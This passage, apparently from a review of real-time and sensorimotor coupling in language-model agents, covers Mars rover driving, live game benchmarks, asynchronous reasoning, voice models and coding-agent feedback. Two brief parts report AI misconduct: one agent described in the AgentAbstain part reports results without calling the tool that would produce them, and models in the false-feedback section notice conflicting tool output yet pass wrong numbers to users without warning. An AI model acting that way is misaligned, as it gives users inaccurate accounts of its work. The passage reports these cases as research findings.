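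This verdict is too easy to earn, since a player who took a century over each move would also pass. An agent can't fail a test of timeliness in an environment that waits for it, so passing is no evidence that it can keep up. A coding agent alone with a folder of files is in the same position. It can be coupled to the files in the stepwise sense and skilled at changing them, but working on them doesn't test whether it can act in time.

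A table tennis table is 2.74 metres long, and a ball travelling at 10 metres a second crosses it in less than 0.3 seconds. If 0.2 seconds pass between the player's observation and the stroke, the ball moves 2 metres in that time, so a player who aimed at where the ball had been would miss. Players therefore predict where the ball will be. If a player misjudges the ball's sideways speed by half a metre a second, the error after 0.2 seconds is 10 cm, which is enough to miss with a bat 15 cm across. A last correction 0.1 seconds before contact would halve the error and let the player hit the ball. *Modularity in motor control* describes work on catching a flying ball that found a similar combination of reactive and predictive processes, through muscle activity that the nervous system recruits intermittently.

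An agent with a delay of five seconds could not play at all, even with better prediction, because it would have to predict the opponent's next several strokes, which depend on its own returns. A robot that worked in steps of a hundredth of a second might play very well, although it too would fail to meet the requirement of influence at every moment.

### Driving a rover once a day

People have driven vehicles on Mars under conditions much like those of a language-model agent with an extremely slow model. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) describes how a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory drove Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004. A radio signal takes 8 to 42 minutes to go to Mars and back, and the team typically sent commands only once per Martian day, or sol. In the morning the rover received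 a list of what to photograph and where to drive. At the end of the sol it sent back images and data, which the team used to plan the next list.

Soviet operators steered the Lunokhod rovers on the Moon directly, by watching pictures from them. This is ruled out on Mars because a rover driving at its top speed of 124 metres an hour would cover between 17 and 87 metres before the earliest possible correction from Earth arrived.

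A loop that closes once a day is quick enough for choosing a route, since rocks and craters stay where they are, but a wheel can dig itself into loose sand within minutes. On 26 April 2005, Opportunity had covered nearly 40 of a planned 90 metres when its wheels began to slip. According to *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005), they kept turning for long enough to have covered the remaining distance, while the rover barely inched forward. It stopped only after a turn at the end of the drive, when it detected that it had not turned properly. The wheels had dug themselves more than 10 cm deep, and getting the rover out took more than five weeks, according to JPL's *Looking Back at Purgatory Dune*.

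The rover had some feedback during that drive. Biesiadecki and colleagues list checks that could run eight times a second and stop the vehicle if it tilted too far or a motor drew too much current. But in the mode they call directed driving, the rover estimated its position by counting wheel turns, which keep adding up when the wheels slip, so the loop was open with respect to slip.

The rovers could also close that loop by comparing successive camera images to measure how far they had actually moved. *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Maimone, Cheng and Matthies) reports that this let the rovers detect unforeseen slip during a drive and compensate for it. In October 2005 the team planned a 45-metre drive for Opportunity with a slip limit of 40%. The rover measured 44.5% slip at the check after the first 5 metres and stopped, according to *Opportunity Backs Out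 Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005). Two sols later it drove back to firmer ground.

The rovers drove more slowly when they checked their motion and surroundings along the way, because their 20-megahertz computers often needed two or three minutes to process a pair of images. A rover that both measured its slip and watched for obstacles covered 6 metres an hour, about a twentieth of its top speed in directed driving. So where the ground looked safe, the planners had the rovers drive without these checks.

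Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has a second processor for this work and avoids that drawback. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover used cameras to measure its slip on over 99% of its driving up to December 2025. The paper classes over 90% of the driving as autonomous, although its breakdown by mode shows that the rover steered itself around obstacles for about 75% of the distance. It averaged 93 metres an hour in that mode, slightly faster than when it followed a path sent from Earth.

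In late 2024 the rover crossed ground so featureless that the camera method kept failing. For one drive the planners required a successful slip check only once every 20 metres, because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for that distance without moving forward. At its usual speed, 20 metres takes about a quarter of an hour. This is much slower than a reflex, but the team chose the interval based on how badly the rover could get stuck between checks.

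The rover's daily schedule has changed in the same way. For more than two years after landing, Perseverance carried out its activities at times the team had fixed in advance. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes the software that took over in October 2023, which adjusts the schedule on the spot to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes.

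Whether the team on Earth is coupled to Mars therefore depends on the process in question. The team is coupled to the rover's route over days, but not to the slipping of a wheel. The team and the rover together are coupled to both. The strict definition would count only the fast loops on board the rover, leaving out the decisions about where to go.

Language models have already done the planners' job in this arrangement. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints that Anthropic's Claude models had generated from orbital images and slope data. Engineers first ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover. The time the models took to generate a route hardly mattered, because the ground was not going to change before the drive and the rover's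 own software responded to conditions along the way.

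## Language-model agents in environments that do not wait

In most tests of language-model agents, the environment pauses until the model acts. Some recent tests remove this pause, and several new designs let a model receive input while it is still generating.

### How to build a test that keeps moving

In an ordinary test, the agent receives an observation, and the environment waits for its action before advancing one step. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave the agent a time limit. If it has no action ready by then, the environment advances with a default action. In their version of Snake, the default is to keep moving in the same direction, so the snake may run into a wall if the agent thinks for too long.

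Seconds are an awkward unit for the time limit, because the same model runs faster on better hardware. Wen and colleagues therefore counted time in tokens. A model takes about the same time to generate each token, so the time for $N$ tokens is roughly

$$T = N \times t,$$

where $t$ is the time per token. With DeepSeek's commercial service, they measured a $t$ of 0.047 seconds. A game that advances every 8,000 tokens then makes one move about every six minutes. People would find this unbearably slow, but a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, can use up 8,000 tokens on a single move.

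In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a shooter game that keeps running while the agents decide. The game and each agent run side by side in separate threads. At fixed intervals, the game writes each agent's latest view to a buffer, a small store that both threads can access. When an agent finishes a decision, it reads the newest view and starts on the next one. It writes each finished action to a second buffer, and the game carries out that action for one step and empties the buffer. If the buffer is empty, the character does nothing for that step.

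### Quick reactions and long plans

Wen and colleagues' Real-Time Reasoning Gym tests agents in three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of moving cars. In Snake, it eats apples that disappear after a while. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a scripted partner. The researchers could make each game harder without making it faster, for example by adding obstacles in Snake.

They compared a quick agent, a planning agent and a combination of the two. The quick agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose a new action at every step. The planning agent used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to work out several moves in advance while the game continued. The combination, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. At medium difficulty, their average scores over the three games, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

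| Tokens per step | Approximate time per step | Quick agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The quick agent's score doesn't change with the pace because it always finishes in time. But at a fixed pace of 8,000 tokens, its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the difficulty rose from easy to hard, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. The planning agent does best when it has plenty of time and fails when it doesn't, because its plans are then for positions that no longer exist.

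In AgileThinker, the planner reasons without interruption about the position it started from. Near the end of each step, the quick model reads the latest position and whatever the planner has written so far, then picks an action. In one game of Snake, the quick agent alone went for the nearest apple and was trapped three steps later. AgileThinker's planner was still reasoning about an old position, but it had already worked out that this apple led to a trap, and the quick model chose a safer one.

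AgileThinker as a whole therefore takes in new information at every step, although its planner still blocks and its plans still arrive late. Its exchange with the game remains discrete. In Snake, it lost to the quick agent at the fastest pace (0.42 to 0.48) and to the planner at the slowest (0.83 to 0.96). Running two models at once also takes more computing power. When the two had to share limited throughput, AgileThinker's score dropped from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, but both scores were still far above those of either model alone.

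Two simpler remedies worked less well. Cutting off R1's reasoning at the time limit usually left no action, because R1 gives its action at the end. R1 could also write a program that chose each move without calling the model. This worked very well in Freeway when R1 had enough time to write the program, since a systematic search finds the best way across. In Snake, such programs never scored above 0.24.

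AgileThinker needs access to the planner's raw reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not provide, so Wen and colleagues ran the full version only on DeepSeek models. They also tested a reduced version on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which the quick model saw only finished plans. At 4,000 tokens per step in Freeway, the reduced version scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the quick agent alone and 0.05 for the planner alone.

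### A shooter game on the clock

In the simplest level of Wang and colleagues' game, a single character has five minutes to collect coins while gun turrets fire at it. The models received both text and images and had their thinking modes switched off, so the game tested fairly quick decisions. In separate runs, the game waited for each action, advanced every 250 milliseconds, or advanced every 40 milliseconds. The researchers also tested a simple bot that follows fixed rules. Scores again run from 0 to 1.

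| Player | Median time per decision | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Rule-based bot | Almost none | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini is by far the best player when the game waits, but the bot is best when the game doesn't. At 250 milliseconds, Gemini loses even to Gemma, a much smaller model that the researchers ran on their own hardware. The ranking of agents in a waiting environment is therefore a poor guide to their ranking in a live one.

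Across the game's levels, Gemini's shooting accuracy fell from 82% when the game waited for its actions to 23% when the game advanced every 40 milliseconds, and the share of turret attacks that hit it rose from 31% to 89%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to outdated decisions, because the target has moved by the time the agent fires. That is surely part of the cause, but Gemini also has an action ready for only about one in eighty steps at that speed, and its character does nothing during the rest. The scores don't separate the effect of acting too late from the effect of acting too rarely. The results might have been quite different if the character had continued its last movement by default.

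Scores against opponents need more careful interpretation. In a level where four characters fight until one is left, the small model Gemma 4 E4B's score rose from 0.07 to 0.11 as the game sped up. The score of a policy that pressed buttons at random also rose, from 0.09 to 0.12. Both scores probably rose because the stronger opponents played worse.

Wang and colleagues also gave Gemini a memory and several steps of ReAct-style reasoning, which increased its median time per decision to 5.9 seconds. In a level where four characters cooperate, these additions raised its score when the game waited, made little difference at 250 milliseconds, and lowered the score at 40 milliseconds.

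### Training in a live environment

All these agents used models that had learned mostly from environments that wait. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on versions of Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger that do not wait. Each step allowed only 50 to 400 tokens, a much faster pace than in Wen and colleagues' tests.

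The training differed from ordinary reinforcement learning in three ways. First, the game kept running during training, so the agent could lose by thinking for too long. Second, each new observation entered the model's text as soon as it occurred, even in the middle of a chain of thought. Third, training began with 1,600 tokens per step and sped up in stages.

The researchers added these changes one at a time in Snake. At 200 tokens per step, a model trained only on games that waited for its move earned 0.16 of the possible reward. Live training raised this to 0.56, and mid-thought observations raised it to 0.94. The gradual speed-up added nothing. At 50 tokens per step, the scores were 0.02, 0.55 and 0.60, and the gradual speed-up raised the last to 0.85. So mid-thought observations helped a lot when the model had more tokens to think with, but at the fastest pace they added little until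 the model had also trained at slower ones.

On a Frogger task held out from training, the model trained on games that wait for each move lost every game at 50 tokens per step because it failed to act. Typically, a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning. A version trained to act within a fixed token budget never lost this way, but it made a fatal wrong move in 76% of games and won 24%. The full method won 69%. At 400 tokens per step, the fixed-budget version won 97% and the full method won 95%.

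Schneider and colleagues' main claim is that, on familiar tasks, their method earned on average 33% more reward than the best alternative without live training, and 55% more on held-out tasks. Its lead over the fixed-budget version, which did have live training, is smaller. They also ran AgileThinker with their model trained in environments that wait, and it averaged only 18% of the reward on held-out tasks, so the two-model design can't be relied on to make up for a lack of live training.

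This design ends blocking within a single model because observations arrive while it generates. The delay remains, but the model controls it and can think longer when no car is coming. On the weaker reading, this meets part of the fourth condition, because the agent controls when it acts. However, the evidence comes from one small model in simple games. The gradual speed-up also requires trainers to control the environment's pace, which they can do in a simulator but not in the physical world.

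### Thinking and replying at the same time

Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Reasoning*, ended blocking without any training. Their method, AsyncReasoning, depends on how language models keep track of word order. For every token it has processed, a model stores some numbers that later tokens consult. Nothing in this store fixes the order of the tokens except information about their positions. Most current models encode position by rotating vectors. If $q$ is the vector that a new token at position $i$ uses to search the store, $k$ is the vector of a stored token at position $j$, and $\rho(\cdot, i)$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

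$$\langle \rho(q,i),\, \rho(k,j) \rangle = \langle \rho(q,i-j),\, k \rangle.$$

The left side is the match between the two tokens, and the right side shows that it depends only on the distance $i-j$. Software can therefore make a whole block of stored text appear earlier or later by adjusting the rotation of $q$, without processing the block again. AsyncReasoning uses this as follows:

1. It stores the user's input, the model's thoughts and its reply as three blocks.
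2. To generate the next token of thought, it presents the blocks in the order input, reply, thoughts. To generate the next token of the reply, it presents them in the order input, thoughts, reply. The model computes both tokens in one pass, so each stream can draw on the latest state of the other.
3. After every paragraph of thought, or every 20 tokens, it inserts a question about whether the thoughts so far are enough to write the next part. If "no" is the more probable answer, the reply pauses. The software then hides the question from the model.
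4. If the user adds something, the software inserts it into all three blocks at the next paragraph break, and the model continues from there.

The open model Qwen3-32B solved 53% of AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, when it thought before replying, but a listener would have heard 1,915 seconds of silence. Without thinking, it solved 20%, with 1.7 seconds of silence. With AsyncReasoning, it solved 49% and began its reply after 5.4 seconds, but the silences totaled 486 seconds. For hard problems, much of the waiting thus moves from before the reply into the middle of it. Some models lost more accuracy, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which fell from 77% to 66%.

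To test late input, Yakushev and colleagues split each problem into an incomplete statement and a later correction or addition. The models recovered almost all of their usual accuracy when the second part came early, and less when it came late. AsyncReasoning removes most of the blocking, although input still has to wait for a paragraph break. It greatly shortens the delay before the first word but remains discrete, because the model still works token by token.

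### Several routines with a shared memory

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, extends this idea to any number of streams. Its software, AsyncLLM, runs a model as several coroutines, routines that make progress over the same period. Each coroutine writes to its own block of memory and can read the others' blocks, including unfinished text.

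One of their agents watches a running computer system for faults such as memory leaks. As each piece of the system's log arrives, one coroutine judges whether it matters, yes or no, in a single pass through the model. If it does, a second coroutine reasons about it in the background while the first continues to check new pieces of the log. A third checks whether that reasoning has reached a finding worth reporting, and a fourth writes the report.

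The researchers tested this agent on 34 monitoring tasks with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An ordinary agent that read the whole log before answering got 21 right. One that reasoned about each piece in turn and could answer early got 16 right, after seeing 59% of the log on average. AsyncLLM got 19 right after seeing 55%. Its three-task lead over the piece-by-piece agent is too small to show that it is more accurate, but it needed substantially fewer passes through the model (3,837 compared with 6,641). The agents needed an instruction to attend only to problems with resource use. Without it, the model reasoned at length about unrelated issues, fell behind the live log, and got less than 10% right.

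Overlapping routines slow each other down. On a single Nvidia H200 chip, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B generated 106 tokens a second with one coroutine and 552 with eight, so each of the eight ran at about two-thirds the speed of one running alone. The model still processed silent video at 4.4 times playback speed and video with speech at 1.8 times. AsyncLLM ends blocking for the agent as a whole and cuts the delay of simple reactions to about one pass. Conclusions that need long reasoning still come late, and input still arrives in pieces, such as video frames or lines of a log.

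Yakushev and colleagues also had models write their own coroutines from a description of the environment. An agent that did this well would control how it interacts with its environment, including what to watch for and when to interrupt itself. Their results in the video game Doom were good in one scenario and poor in another, and they call the ability unreliable.

### Voice models that listen while they speak

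Turn-taking is especially awkward in live conversation, because people interrupt, hesitate and say "mm-hm" while someone else is talking. An older kind of voice assistant transcribes speech with one program, writes a reply with a language model, and then reads the reply aloud with a third program. Newer voice models often work in full duplex, meaning they listen, reason and speak at the same time. Many pair a fast speaking part with a slower part that reasons in the background, and some have a module that detects interruptions so that the assistant can stop and change its answer.

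A full-duplex model keeps receiving the user's words while it talks. As in AgileThinker, the speaking part can respond promptly while the results of long reasoning arrive later. Developers have often had to choose between speech and long reasoning. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni family, for example, one model can speak but does not reason at length first, and another reasons at length but produces no speech.

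AsyncReasoning illustrates how much silence overlapping can save. On spoken math problems that take several steps, the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B got 70% right after thinking in silence for 202 seconds, and 57% right when it answered within a second. With overlapping streams, it got 66% right with 2.6 seconds of silence, which is still a long pause in a conversation.

Listening while speaking also brings back the problem of reafference, because the microphone picks up the assistant's own voice from the loudspeaker. A device that mistook this sound for the user's voice would keep interrupting itself. Phones and smart speakers use echo cancellation, which estimates from the outgoing loudspeaker signal how it will sound at the microphone and subtracts that estimate from the microphone's input. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed this scheme for animals. In these devices, though, the audio software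 subtracts the echo before any sound reaches the language model.

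## Acting and sensing through text commands

A coding agent usually works in a folder of files that changes only when the agent changes it, with no game clock or interrupting speaker to deal with. Its commands and observations are both text. The record of a small repair is therefore short enough to check step by step.

### One small repair

Suppose a Python project has a function, `average`, that divides the sum of a list of numbers by the list's length. A user reports that it crashes when the list is empty. An agent could fix this with six commands.

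| Command | What comes back | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| List the folder | `stats.py`, `test_stats.py` | Which folder the command names, and what is in it |
| Print `stats.py` | The code of `average` | What anyone last saved in that file |
| Edit the function to return 0 for an empty list | A message that the edit succeeded | Whether the text to be replaced is in the file |
| Run the tests | One passes, one fails with `assert 0 is None` | What the new code does, and what the tests demand |
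| Edit again, to return `None` | A message that the edit succeeded | Whether the text to be replaced is in the file |
| Run the tests | `2 passed` | What the new code does, and what the tests demand |

An agent's commands correspond to movement, and the printed results correspond to sensation. Listing files and printing their contents are like eye movements, since they change what the agent senses without changing the files. Editing a file is more like moving an object by hand. Running the tests is like squeezing a sponge, because the result shows how the code behaves when it runs.

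The last column lists the lawful dependencies. If the commands varied freely, as Buhrmann and colleagues' definition requires, the results would vary in regular ways. All agents with the same permissions in this folder share that sensorimotor environment but take different paths through it. For example, an agent that had printed `test_stats.py` first would have needed only one edit.

Once the agent has read the function, the first test run is the only step whose result it could not have predicted. The user never said what the average of an empty list should be, so the agent had to find that in the project's files. Real repairs take more steps. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,745 public records of agents repairing software in *To Run or Not to Run* and counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task. Runs late in a repair succeeded more often than early ones.

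### What the interface lets an agent sense

Developers choose what a coding agent can sense. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) introduced the term agent-computer interface for the commands an agent can use and the format of the results. They argued that language models are a new kind of computer user. A person can skim past irrelevant output, but every line takes up room in a model's context and can distract it. They found that GPT-4 Turbo struggled with an ordinary Linux shell, which has no simple command for changing a few lines of a file and gives no feedback on an invalid edit.

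The SWE-agent scaffold shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. In one example, the agent is looking at line 401 of a 3,093-line file. It replaces lines 404 to 407, and the viewer immediately displays the new version. A syntax checker discards edits that would break the code and shows the agent the error. When a command succeeds without output, the scaffold displays a message saying so, since the agent might otherwise mistake the lack of output for failure.

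The researchers tested variants of this interface on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from Python projects that uses tests to check whether a repair works. All variants used GPT-4 Turbo.

| Interface | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| All earlier observations kept in full | 15.0% |
| Whole file shown in place of 100 lines | 12.7% |
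| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Linux shell only | 11.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

The agent did worse when shown more text. When it saw search results one at a time, it tended to look through every match until it ran out of money or context, and it did worse than with no search commands. These results fit O'Regan's idea of the scene as an outside memory, because the agent did better with a small movable window than with a full copy of the file. But the explanation may simply be that GPT-4 Turbo handled long inputs badly. The paper's main reported gain over the shell is 10.7 points, rather than the 7 here, because it is measured against a shell agent with no worked example in its prompt.

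Interfaces now affect how an agent goes about fixing a bug more than whether it succeeds. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, compared six interfaces with similar capabilities on 65 bugs, using three models and ten attempts each, for 11,700 runs. Each model's success rate was similar across interfaces. But small tools for searching, viewing and editing, like those Claude Code provides alongside the shell, made success more repeatable. With the weakest model, the measured rate at which nine attempts at the same bug all succeeded rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. A search tool that accepts plain English led agents to more of the relevant files, but also to more irrelevant ones. Agents that wrote Python instead of making individual tool calls needed 41.6% fewer steps. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, also found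 that pass rates were statistically tied when they removed most of the tools from Claude Code and Codex. According to *Lita* (2025), strong models manage with a terminal alone, while weaker ones still need explicit editing tools.

Current scaffolds still limit how much text the model reads. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 56,164 observations from coding agents and found that scaffolds had truncated only 0.92% of them, since most tools return little text. When the scaffold added advice to a truncated observation, such as a suggestion to narrow the search, 76.9% of the agents' next commands did so, compared with 44.0% when it only noted that text was missing.

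Desktop software, which agents can also operate by writing code, is harder to sense through text. A person who moves an object in a 3D drawing program sees it move, but an agent that moves it with a line of code has to request the new position. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) define observability as whether an interface reveals the result of a change at the same level at which the agent made it. They held the model and tasks fixed and varied only the software release. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 33% of the tasks with an old release of the map-making program QGIS and 65% with a recent one. They attribute the improvement mainly to clearer descriptions and commands closer to what users want, while observability remained poor in every release.

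### Working without feedback

Agents that rely on feedback at every step should do much worse without it. Lin and colleagues tested this with Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.5), Codex (GPT-5.2) and the open-source agent OpenCode (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B). Each agent attempted the same 200 bugs twice, once free to run tests and once told not to run any, in an environment without the project's dependencies.

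| Agent | Fixed without tests | Fixed with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| Codex | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenCode | 10.0% | 10.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ran tests anyway, so the researchers blocked its test commands for 100 of the bugs. It fixed 63% of them with less than half as many tokens, compared with 67% when it could test freely.

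Lin and colleagues give two reasons: the two commercial agents usually found the right file by reading, and more than half of their repairs took a single edit. The agents also often ran the wrong tests, which could pass while the bug remained. Among the bugs Claude Code failed to fix in both conditions, its own tests passed at least once in 81% of the cases where it ran any after editing. For Codex the figure was 100%.

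The experiment removed only one source of feedback, since the agents could still read every file. The bugs are public, so the models' training data may have included some of them. The two conditions rarely produced identical repairs, which is evidence against simple recitation, but familiarity with the bugs could still have influenced the repairs in subtler ways. The sample of 100 bugs per comparison is too small to rule out a modest benefit from testing.

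Feedback seems to matter more on less familiar tasks. A model that has read a lot of Python can often predict what a short program will do, and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) mentions a system that predicts test results this way with over 98% precision and recall. In *SimuVerity* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 built engineering models in the simulation program Simulink, and its results dropped sharply on ten tasks when it could no longer run the simulations. The researchers had picked tasks it already did well, so chance alone would produce some of the drop. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses bugs from the behaviour of the running program. It solved 8.0 to 8.9 percentage points more of the harder SWE-bench Pro tasks than simpler agents, but feedback is not the only difference between it and them.

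Agents sometimes invent observations when they lack the tool that would provide them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case that required an unavailable verification tool. One agent reported results without calling any tool, while Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and offered the user three options.

### False feedback

Without feedback, a model has only its expectations to rely on, whereas false feedback conflicts with them. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) changed only what a search returned, keeping the loop, the prompt and the commands the same. They scored answers to HotpotQA questions from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct answer.

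| What the search returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The right passages | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| Nothing | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Passages from the wrong pages | 4.7 | 2.8 |

GPT-4o could answer many of these questions from memory, but it got almost nothing right when given wrong passages. Both models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the results returned by a web search, a second language model and a program that runs code. On average, 14 models adopted a plausible false answer from the search in 68.0% of cases. In a smaller test of the search alone, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other leading models did so about half the time.

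In the code test, the models evaluated arithmetic expressions, and the researchers changed every number in the tool's output by between 1% and a factor of two, reversing its sign half the time. The models reported the wrong number in 35.5% of cases, and in 33.5% of cases where they had solved the problem correctly without the tool. Individual models ranged from 4.9% for Meta's Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. Six of the models adopted the wrong number in 40.2% of cases when it came from their own tool call, but in 1.8% when the user supplied the same output.

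The models often had the information to reject the false result. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong number, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. In von Holst and Mittelstaedt's terms, the models detected a mismatch between the sensed and expected values but reported the sensed value anyway. Trusting a calculator over mental arithmetic is usually sensible, but these models hardly ever warned the user. An instruction to verify suspicious results lowered adoption of false ones from 40.2% to 30.4%.

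False feedback therefore influences agents' actions far more than Lin and colleagues' result would suggest. Agents can work without test results when their expectations are accurate, but once a result arrives, it often outweighs those expectations.

None of these experiments delayed true feedback. When the model and its environment each wait for the other, the model would receive the same text whether the tests took ten seconds or an hour, so delay alone should change little unless someone edits the files in the meantime. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested a late correction. When Qwen2.5-7B received a wrong passage followed by correct ones, it scored 39.1, most of the way back to its score with correct passages throughout.

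### The octopus and the deleted file

The influence of feedback bears on an argument about whether language models understand words at all. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published it in 2020, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) retell it in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages along a seabed cable. An extremely clever octopus listens in until it has learned the patterns of their conversation, then starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help defending against a bear, it fails because it has never had access to the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

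Some accounts of how words get their meaning don't require action. On one view, a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words, which a model can learn from text. On another, a speaker can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that has long used the name, and language models may be able to refer to things in the same way.

Another reply to the octopus argument is based on agents. When an agent deletes a file, the next listing lacks the file's name and a command to print it fails. The octopus's messages never had consequences it could check. For an agent, the word "delete" is part of a command that changes something, and the agent can read the result afterwards. Van Duijn and colleagues think this supplies the kind of connection between perception and action that sceptics asked for and weakens the premise of the argument.

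Although a shell only sends back text, that text depends on what the agent has done to the machine, and the files the agent acts on are the things that the word "file" refers to. This contact covers only part of the vocabulary. It extends to files, folders and programs, but not to things outside the computer, such as bears.

The model also knew how to use "delete" before it ever ran a command. Acting changes its weights only if developers train it on records of what agents did, as Anthropic reports doing for its standard tools. According to van Duijn and colleagues, no one has tested whether acting changes how a model represents such words. For now, the deleted file shows that an agent's words can have consequences for it, but not that the model understands those words better as a result.

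### Limits of this contact

An agent working through text senses its environment only when it issues a command. If a colleague changes `stats.py` after the agent has printed it, the agent keeps working from the old text until something prompts it to look again. A sudden change in a scene normally produces a flicker that draws people's gaze. Most scaffolds provide no comparable signal, so in this respect a coding agent is always like the observers in change blindness experiments. Developers could fix this by having the scaffold notify the agent when files change.

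The input is also already a description. O'Regan and Noë's submarine engineers had to discover what their scrambled dials meant, whereas a coding agent reads messages that programmers wrote for people, in a language the model knows from training. The agent's contact with its environment is still real, because whether `assert 0 is None` appears depends on what the code does, but it is limited to what someone has made a program print. The agent has also skipped much of the learning that sensorimotor theorists consider central.

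The environment mostly stays the same until the model acts. A deleted file may cause the user serious trouble, but it does the model no harm. The closest the model comes to being harmed is running short of context. Lin and colleagues found that when OpenCode could test freely, the output crowded its limited context and it more often produced no repair. This can end a run early, but it does not affect the next one.

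### How the case meets the four conditions

A coding agent meets the closed-loop condition. The best evidence is the false-feedback experiments, which show that a tool's output can change what the agent does even when that output contradicts the agent's own knowledge.

A language-model agent partly meets the condition of mastery. Its commands have regular effects on what it reads, and it uses these effects skilfully, as when it narrows a search after the output is cut off or runs a test to learn something it couldn't learn from the files it has read. The models' response to altered feedback counts against full mastery. They often noted that a result was wrong but still passed it on, whereas people who put on new glasses see the world as warped until they adapt.

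The condition of timely and ongoing contact has two parts. A coding agent working alone with its files is coupled to them in the stepwise sense, like someone playing chess by post, but its contact is timely only because the files don't change between its commands. With an ordinary scaffold, that contact also lapses whenever the agent isn't running a command.

Whether the agent regulates itself depends on how self-regulation is defined. In the weaker sense, the agent regulates much of the exchange, with control divided as in the Codex example. It does not regulate itself in the enactivist sense, because the user and the tests determine what counts as a good repair, and the agent has nothing of its own to maintain.

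## Computer use by screenshot and click

A computer-use agent has to infer from a screenshot what its last action did, since most programs don't display a text result such as `2 passed`. Interfaces designed for people convey much of their information through movement. A page slides as the user scrolls, a menu unfolds under the pointer, and a notification fades after a few seconds. The agent usually sees none of this movement because it looks at the screen once per turn.

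### From one screenshot to the next

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a message that is already typed into a chat window. One turn goes like this:

1. The scaffold captures the screen as an image.
2. The model's image encoder divides the picture into small patches and converts them into a form that the language model can process alongside text.
3. The model writes out some reasoning about what the screen shows and decides to click "Send".
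4. The model, or a smaller one trained to find things on screens, turns this decision into coordinates.
5. The scaffold converts the coordinates to the real screen's resolution and passes the click to the operating system.
6. The scaffold pauses for a fixed time so that the application can respond.
7. The scaffold captures the next screenshot.

In an ordinary scaffold, each step starts only when the one before it has finished, so this is a blocking loop.

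Some agents also read a structured description of the interface, which lists its buttons and text fields. Of the 40 open-source agents that Shao, Liu and colleagues examined in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), 58% relied only on screenshots, 15% only on such descriptions, and 27% on both. Screenshots take up a lot of context. One of these agents kept 20 high-resolution screenshots, an estimated 255,503 tokens, although its model could take only 199,000.

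### Where the seconds go

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop programs. Agent S2 checks the result of each action before planning the next, while GTA1 drafts several plans at once and has a second model choose among them.

| Activity | Share of Agent S2's time | Share of GTA1's time |
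|---|---|---|
| Planning the next action | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Checking the last action | 33.6% | – |
| Choosing among plans | – | 22.5% |
| Locating the target | 3.9% | 1.8% |
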